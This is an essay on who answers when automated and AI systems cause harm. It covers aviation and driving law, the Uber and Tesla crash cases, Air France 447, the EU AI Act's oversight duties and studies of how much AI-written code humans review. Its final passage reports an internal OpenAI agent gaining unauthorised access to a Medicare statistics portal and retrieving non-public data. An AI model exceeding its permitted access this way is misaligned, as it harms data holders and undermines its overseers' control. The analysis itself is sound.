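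The regulation therefore combines responsibility with authority and a duty to give an account. It does not mention compensation, manufacturers or airlines, and "directly" responsible does not mean solely responsible. The airline rules printed by the US government's publisher, GPO (2013), make the captain responsible for the safety of everyone on board and give the captain unlimited authority over the crew. But they also make the airline responsible for operational control, and the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning the flight.

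The regulator enforces such rules mainly by imposing fines and suspending or revoking licences, as it did with the Northwest pilots who overflew Minneapolis. Families seeking compensation rely on other laws. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline pay proven losses for a passenger's death up to a limit, now 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000), even if nobody was at fault. Above that limit, the airline can avoid paying if it proves it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

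Manufacturers are separately liable under product liability law. Boeing, for example, accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. A manufacturer can still cite the pilot's duties to argue that the crew's employer should bear part of the loss. So a captain can be the final authority under 91.3 while the airline and the manufacturer pay all the compensation, and neither payment proves that the captain did anything wrong.

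### The driver in the road convention

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic goes further than the aviation rule, because it requires control as well as responsibility. Under Article 13.1, drivers must have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", so that they can take proper care and always perform the required manoeuvres. The rest of Article 13.1 is about adjusting speed to the road, the weather and the traffic, so it was evidently written with careless drivers in mind, not computers. Article 8 also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver.

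An amendment that took effect in 2016 largely removed the doubt that Inagaki and Sheridan had raised about automatic braking. A system that influences how a vehicle drives now counts as compatible with Article 13.1 if it meets the UN's technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Hard protection is therefore permissible if it meets those regulations, and soft protection is permissible even if it does not.

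Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle counts as meeting the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national legislation on how such vehicles operate. This applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so a car that can legally drive itself in one country may need a human driver in another.

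The article removes an obstacle but does not settle who takes the driver's place when a speeding fine is due, a pedestrian is owed compensation or a death leads to court. Each country has to decide that for itself. The United States, which never joined the 1968 convention, has left much of it to the states.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. Cars that need a supervising driver therefore cannot be authorised, and their drivers remain fully responsible for them.

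Most of this scheme is not yet in force. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that in October 2026 Parliament had not yet approved the safety principles the scheme depends on, and that a further consultation on the wider rules was still to come. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

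The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in an authorised vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so because its self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. The immunity covers minor offences as well as dangerous and careless driving, even if somebody dies. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the government's official notes, justifies the immunity on the grounds that the user-in-charge doesn't have to monitor the road and that many traffic offences are strict, meaning that a driver can be guilty without having been careless. Without the immunity, courts would have to convict people for the way a car drove itself.

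For everything else, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence, users-in-charge must be licensed, sober and awake, and must stay in the driving seat. They can watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over, but can't use a mobile phone. They must also pay tolls, and they are responsible for where the car is parked once they choose to leave it. They lose the immunity if tampering with the car's equipment lets it drive itself outside its authorised conditions and they knowingly allow this.

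When a human needs to take over, for example because the car is leaving the type of road it is authorised for, the car issues a transition demand, an instruction for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period and signal when it ends. The immunity then ends, and the user-in-charge has a driver's responsibilities even if they haven't taken control. But the car must also deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity.

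The Act does not fix the length of the transition period. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least 10 seconds, which the government's call for evidence describes as a de facto international benchmark. Drivers in the takeover experiments typically began to respond in much less than 10 seconds but could need much longer to steer steadily. A user-in-charge could therefore be legally responsible for the car after 10 seconds without yet controlling it well.

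The Act partly allows for this. Suppose the car approaches a queue too fast, hands over control, and the driver brakes but still hits the last vehicle. The driver is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless the driver's own conduct after the handover fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This is close to Reason's substitution test, but it compares the driver with a good driver rather than with what most drivers would have done. The protection doesn't cover a driver who drifts out of the lane when the car did nothing wrong.

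To rely on the immunity for what the car did while driving itself, users-in-charge must prove that they were in that role at the time and the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car mishandled their failure to take over, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the best evidence is probably in the car's records. The Act lets ministers require companies to collect and share data, and much of the immunity's practical value will depend on whether accused drivers can obtain that data.

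### Who answers instead of the driver

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be its manufacturer or software developer. This entity has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle keeps meeting the standard for self-driving. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The government proposed the standard of a careful and competent human driver in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the safety principles. It added that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic.

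If an authorised car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can fine the entity, make it compensate people who suffered loss or inconvenience, or suspend the car's authorisation. As with a speeding offence, the government does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. Under the Act, these companies face criminal punishment mainly for withholding safety information or giving false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If a company was honest about its system but its car kills someone, it may therefore face a large civil penalty and no criminal conviction, unless its conduct was bad enough to amount to corporate manslaughter.

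The government can also require the company to name one person, with that person's consent, who is responsible for the information the company provides. This keeps some of the advantage of holding one identified person responsible, but that person answers for something they can check, rather than for every movement of thousands of cars.

Vehicles with nobody who can take over must have a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a driverless delivery van that sets off with mud on a sensor. The driving system may have been well designed, but somebody still had to check that the van was fit to leave. Companies that relied on drivers for such checks will need another way to do them.

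British law will make it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without either a person in a position to control it or licensed oversight. According to the official notes, the purpose is to ensure that "a human or corporate entity" is responsible for operating the vehicle at all times, so the responsible party can be a company.

The rules for compensation are different. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an earlier Act, from 2018, confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Under that Act, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out which sensor failed or who wrote the faulty code, and is compensated even if the driver is immune from prosecution.

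### Germany keeps the driver and makes the keeper pay

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 so that a driver can turn away from the road while an automated system drives. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it is outside the conditions it was built for. For example, if all the other drivers are honking, a German driver might have to react even without an alert from the car. A British user-in-charge has no such general duty.

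The German duty offers some protection against a system that fails without detecting the fault, which is the failure Bainbridge feared most. But it requires people who are allowed to stop watching to recognise when they need to start again. Courts will have to decide which circumstances were obvious, knowing that an accident followed. The British transition demand gives drivers a clearer signal, but it relies on the car to send it.

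A further amendment in 2021 allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", who must be human but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor has real authority over a few slow decisions, while the vehicle makes the fast ones itself. When the vehicle cannot continue on its own, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to assess and approve, which is roughly level 5 on Sheridan's scale. The supervisor can also shut down the driving system. The vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state while it waits for a decision.

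German law makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries caused by its operation, whether or not the keeper was at fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. The legislature doubled the maximum payable under these rules for death and injury caused by an automated driving function, from €5 million to €10 million per accident. Cars with such functions must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system prompts the driver to take over.

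| | Great Britain (mostly not yet in force) | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driving seat while the car drives itself | Immune from offences arising from how it drives | Still the driver, with reduced duties |
| When that person must take over | When the car demands it | When the car demands it, or when the need is obvious |
| Oversight if there is no driver | A licensed operator, which can be a company | A human technical supervisor |
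| First source of compensation | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, through compulsory insurance |

German criminal law also differs from British and French law in that only human beings can commit crimes. Authorities can fine a company but cannot prosecute it for manslaughter. If a self-driving car in Germany killed someone because of many small mistakes by different engineers, a court might find no individual culpable enough to convict, although the victim's family would still be entitled to compensation.

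### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was employed to watch the road and intervene if the system failed.

The NTSB found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The developers had also made the system wait one second before responding to an emergency, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. They had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking while their system was driving. Uber had thus reduced the harm from unnecessary braking by relying more heavily on Vasquez.

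Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, looking up about a second before the crash. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard, and gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona's lax oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed the road away from a pedestrian crossing while impaired by drugs.

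In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and did not publish detailed reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

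Some writers treat Vasquez as a moral crumple zone, but the description is only partly accurate. She had working controls and enough time to react, and she knowingly stopped paying attention, as the Northwest pilots did. The NTSB's findings also give good reasons to blame Uber, which put one person in a monotonous job and seldom checked whether she was doing it. The outcome is hard to defend as a complete judgement on who was at fault. Criminal procedure better explains it, since a driver filmed looking at a phone is much easier to prosecute than a company with a weak safety culture. Because of her plea, no jury decided how far Uber's failings reduced her guilt.

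### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can consider the responsibility of the driver and the manufacturer together. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it, but he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

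In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American website Electrek, puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

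The 33 per cent is a share of the loss and does not measure how badly Tesla behaved. Dividing the loss lets a court hold a manufacturer liable without excusing the driver, which is hard to do when investigators look for one main cause.

Punitive damages punish the defendant in a civil case without a criminal conviction. Under Florida law, claimants need clear and convincing evidence to get them, a stricter standard than for compensation but less strict than for proof of a crime. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The cap would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, but if it counts the whole loss, the existing $200 million award is below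 the cap.

The parties disagree about whether McGee's conduct was independent of Tesla's. The plaintiffs argue that defects in the car contributed to the crash and that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

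A manufacturers' association supporting Tesla objects that the $243 million verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This objection is weaker if the product contributes to the recklessness. A manufacturer that sells a system able to steer for long periods can foresee that some drivers will stop watching, as Victor and Tivesten's test-track results suggest. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both associations have an interest in the outcome, and the verdict alone doesn't show whether liability does more to improve safety or to hinder innovation.

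Britain is trying to prevent disputes about what drivers were led to believe. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) sets out regulations that reserve words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for vehicles the government has authorised or listed. The regulations take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

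### Air France flight 447

French prosecutors can charge companies with manslaughter, and they charged Airbus and Air France over the crash of flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. Alarms sounded and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then climbed until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

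The official investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew had mishandled the sensor problem and caused the stall, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). Prosecutors focused on what the companies had failed to do beforehand, and had to prove both that the companies had been negligent and that this negligence had caused the crash. Associated Press' *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* repeats the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor tube since at least 2002.

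The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. It accepted that they had made mistakes, but a criminal conviction required a definite causal link to the deaths, and the court was not satisfied that there was one. It still held the companies liable in civil law, where it was enough that their mistakes had made the accident more likely.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus and convicted both companies of manslaughter. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the court found Airbus had underestimated the sensor problems and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and faulted Air France over pilot training. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. On this reasoning, when a crew makes a mistake in a situation it wasn't trained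 for, the mistake is a result of the company's negligence and so doesn't break the causal chain between that negligence and the crash.

This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it applies equally to Three Mile Island. But the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is harder to reconcile with the investigators' account of how the pilots flew. The companies' negligence could have caused the crash even if the pilots were also at fault, so the court could convict Airbus and Air France without clearing the pilots, who had died and could not be tried. The phrase is best taken as a ruling on criminal liability, not as proof that no other crew would have done better. The French pilots' union made a more careful claim, objecting to putting responsibility *solely* on the crew.

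The appeal court fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter regardless of the number of deaths. Either company takes in that much revenue in a few minutes. The families' compensation is separate. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, which reviews how judges applied the law and does not retry the facts.

A Paris court imposed the same fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair on 28 September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). A Swiftair aircraft chartered by Air Algérie had crashed in the Sahel in 2014. French investigators found that ice had probably blocked engine sensors after the crew failed to switch on the ice protection. The automatic throttle then let the speed fall while the autopilot held the altitude, until the aircraft stalled.

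Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on flight 447, told the Associated Press that he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison. French law makes that difficult. Since 2000, a person who contributed indirectly to a death has been guilty of manslaughter only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a danger they could not have been unaware of. A company, however, can be guilty because of ordinary negligence by people acting for it. A court can therefore convict an airline for inadequate training even when no individual manager's fault was serious enough for a conviction.

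## Who answers when AI systems act with little supervision

The Paris court could convict Airbus and Air France because it traced the crash of flight 447 to things people had done, such as underestimating a known sensor problem. Tracing harm to a human decision is harder when a machine has learned its behaviour. Investigators could find the rule that made MCAS push the nose of the 737 MAX down, because a programmer had written it. Most modern AI systems have no such rule. Engineers supply examples or rewards, and a training process adjusts a vast set of numbers until the results look good. Afterwards the engineers may be unable to explain why the system did one thing and not another.

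AI systems can also do far more work than a supervisor can check, even one who would recognise every mistake. A captain supervises one aircraft, but one programmer can have several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) writing code at the same time.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. He began with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and under what conditions, and the operator takes control on that basis. The manufacturer is responsible for the result if the machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible if it works as specified. This is fair because each of them can predict what the machine will do and can choose to act differently.

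A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so the manufacturer can't specify in a manual what it will do after a year of experience, and the operator can't look it up. Matthias concluded that neither has the control that responsibility requires. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so society would have to face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

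Many current systems fit this description only loosely. Developers usually stop training a version of a language model before releasing it, so they can test what customers will use. But testers can try only a small part of what users will ask, and a model may behave differently once somebody connects it to new tools. Matthias was right that nobody can predict everything such a system will do.

Someone can have enough control over an AI system to be responsible for harm it causes, even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Responsibility depends on whether they could foresee the kind of harm and had a reasonable way to avoid it. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest, for example, is to blame for the fire even though they can't predict which trees will burn.

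### Who might fill the gap

The people who chose to use the system are the obvious candidates to answer for what it does. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, point out that somebody other than the AI always authorises its introduction. They call the organisation's decision to adopt it the decisive moment. A hospital that installs a diagnostic tool knows that such tools make mistakes, even if it can't predict which diagnoses will be wrong. It can decide what to use the tool for and who checks the results.

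This works less well for a small clinic that buys an approved tool and cannot test it. Most of the responsibility then falls on the developer and on whoever approved the tool. Even careful testing might have missed some harms, and in those cases nobody may be to blame.

Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, do not hold the adopter solely responsible. Their example is Noah, a composite of real patients, who washes his hands compulsively. He joins a trial of a wristband that senses rising stress and prompts him to use techniques he learned in therapy. His therapists understand little about how the wristband processes data, and it can't detect its own malfunctions. If it learns from his reactions, its behaviour will become harder to understand.

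Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises in the whole network of people, organisations and devices, and that no single party can take it on fully. They warn that therapists, technicians and parents may therefore each assume that someone else is handling the problem. They recommend, among other things, that designs stay explainable and open to revision, that developers keep validating the data and models, and that therapists remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor.

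This is a good description of who knows what, but Noah's parents still wouldn't know whom to call when the wristband goes wrong. Kropp and Renner say they are not offering a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility, but their remark about the decision to adopt suggests one. The clinic that brought the device into Noah's treatment could be the first to answer for it, without excusing the manufacturer.

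Other philosophers think Matthias exaggerated the problem. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding reasons and correcting behaviour, and that these are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. The distinctions between duty, fault and liability support part of his argument. Matthias wrote of both moral responsibility and liability, but the law can make someone pay without fault or foresight, as Germany does with the keepers of cars. A company can also have a duty to explain what its system did, even if nobody expected it.

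So the gap, where it exists, is a gap in blame. Accidents with nobody at fault are not new, but a company can now choose to use a system nobody understands because it is cheaper or works better, and then plead ignorance when the system causes harm. Such a company caused its own ignorance, like Aristotle's drunkard, though it may still have a good excuse if it took reasonable precautions.

### Meaningful human control

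The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where nearly everyone agreed that people should stay in control but disagreed about what that required. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for such control.

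The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and its possible effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians, designed by people who understand when it fails, could satisfy both even though the driver has no time to intervene. Having a person approve every output without understanding it would satisfy neither. The theory is therefore easier to reconcile with Inagaki's machine-initiated takeovers than Billings's rule is, because it allows control to come from the whole arrangement, not only from the operator.

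Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the theory into four properties that engineers can aim for. One is that the system should have an explicit operating domain with moral as well as technical limits. Another is that people and machines should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A third is that explicit records should link what the system does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

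The remaining property, which bears most directly on the dispute over operators, is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Drawing on earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. People given the final say without it become "mere subjects to be blamed in case something goes wrong".

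This is close to Billings's claim that responsible people need effective authority, and an employer can meet that requirement by making the overseer responsible for less. That is usually cheaper than giving the overseer more time and better information, but it is fair only if someone else takes responsibility for the rest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans can have, so the rest must go to engineers, managers or other people.

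The proposal's main weakness is that it offers no way to measure whether responsibility and ability match. Critics also complain that meaningful human control is ill-defined, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral disagreement will leave the limits of a system's proper domain unclear. The principle is most useful for exposing gross mismatches, such as those in recruitment.

### A manager who approves a shortlist

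In one scenario, job candidates record video answers to fixed questions. An AI system scores their creativity, conscientiousness and willingness to learn from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the candidates who reach it. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. A manager then decides whom to hire, and may do little more than approve the system's recommendations.

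The manager has final authority on paper, but the list contains only people who passed. The manager might notice a weak candidate on it but can't notice a strong one who is missing. Reviewing everyone may not be practical, since watching 15 minutes of recorded answers from each of 500 people would take 125 hours.

The manager can reasonably answer for choosing badly among the people on the list, if there was time to watch their recordings. The employer has to answer for the pass mark and for buying a system that gives no reasons for its results, and the developers have to answer for the training data. A system trained on how successful current employees look and sound may favour people who resemble them, even if the employer bought it to increase diversity.

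A doctor who approves an AI diagnosis can usually check it better than the manager can, by examining the patient or ordering another test. But a doctor with 60 scans to read before lunch may not have time to do either, and would then be closer to the manager's position.

Recent experiments suggest that giving people the evidence isn't enough to make them use it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Participants had the candidates' CVs and were free to disagree with the recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

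Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. A specialist's signature under an AI recommendation is therefore not strong evidence of an independent judgement. These were test readings with an unusually high share of wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often patients come to harm.

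### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

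Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table adds what each item might mean for the hiring manager.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the hiring manager would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Its error rates, including those for different groups of candidates |
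| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | A chance to judge some recordings before seeing the scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what the score measures |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Access to the rejected candidates, and no penalty for disagreeing |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to halt automatic rejections |

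The scenario's system would fail on several of these. The law's wording could still allow a provider to do too little. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of over-reliance, but Skitka's students relied on a faulty aid even after she had warned them about it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks should work better than two people working together, whom Skitka and Mosier found no more reliable than one, as long as the second person doesn't defer to the first.

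Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer therefore can't assign it to a junior assistant who isn't allowed to reject the system's recommendations. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk covered by the Act, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work, and must tell job candidates if it helps make decisions about them.

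Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator might treat time as part of the necessary support, but an employer could give a trained manager full authority and then assign them 300 decisions a day. Time is as important as training under the standard of commensurate responsibility.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

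Under the Act, authorities will be able to fine providers and deployers for breaking its rules, but it has no general rule on who is liable to the victim when oversight fails. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on organisations more than on the individual overseer, though a self-employed doctor could be both deployer and overseer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products expressly covers software, but only for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for harms such as injury and damaged property but not for a lost job opportunity, so a rejected job candidate would have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

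Data protection law already discourages employers from using a human as a rubber stamp. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an automated job rejection might still count as solely automated even if a manager signs it.

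### How much AI output people actually review

Programming provides the best data on how much people can review, because software companies record who checked what. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. They reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

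| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

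The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This counts against the assumption that less human review must mean worse software. Automated review may have caught many of the mistakes, or human reviewers may not have caught many before. But reversals are a crude measure that misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use, and He and colleagues consider the effects an upper bound, not an industry average.

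When a reviewer approves a change without comment, a manager can learn almost nothing from the approval about whether the reviewer had effective authority over the change. The reviewer may still have read the code, since good code may need no comment. But reviewers who had to go through twice as many changes, while their company counted completed changes, had less time for each and a reason not to delay any.

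Evidence from publicly available code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, about 80 per cent were formally reviewed by someone other than the author, and this rate stayed roughly level. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate was already lower in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, and then fell below 30 per cent.

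Reviewers increasingly use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 per cent said they checked whether AI comments were valid. Between 13 and 23 per cent had AI generate comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that people turned to AI review because they had more to review. Self-reports probably overstate how carefully people check, and a reviewer who relies on an AI summary to judge AI-written code may overlook problems that both systems miss.

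### Making the submitter answer for AI-written code

Open-source projects, which accept code from volunteers, have had to decide who answers for code written by AI. The Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI tools but does not let an AI agent sign off a contribution. The human submitter must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

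LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programming languages, has a similar rule with a more practical test. Contributors must read AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The project also bars agents from acting in its discussions and code repositories without human approval. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that simulates computers, went further in 2025 and declined contributions believed to contain AI-generated code. They worried mainly about copyright, because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code and nobody could be sure of that for AI output.

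Making submitters answer for their code is fairer than making a driver answer for an automatic brake, because volunteers don't have to act within seconds. Someone who doesn't understand a change can keep studying it, ask for help or leave it out. The rule also protects reviewers, whose time is scarce, from people who would send them whatever a machine produced. LLVM's requirement that submitters answer questions is probably the most useful part, because it tests their understanding before the code goes in, when accountability helps most.

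The same rule is harder to justify in a company that sets output targets. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer submitted about two pull requests per working day. An employee who has to meet an output target may not be free to spend a day understanding one change, and is then in a position more like that of the captain at Dryden than that of the volunteer. The employer can fairly ask developers to answer for their code only if it accepts that they will sometimes submit less code.

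### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A rule about submitters does not cover cases where an agent acts without anyone submitting anything. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

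OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after searching through records of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

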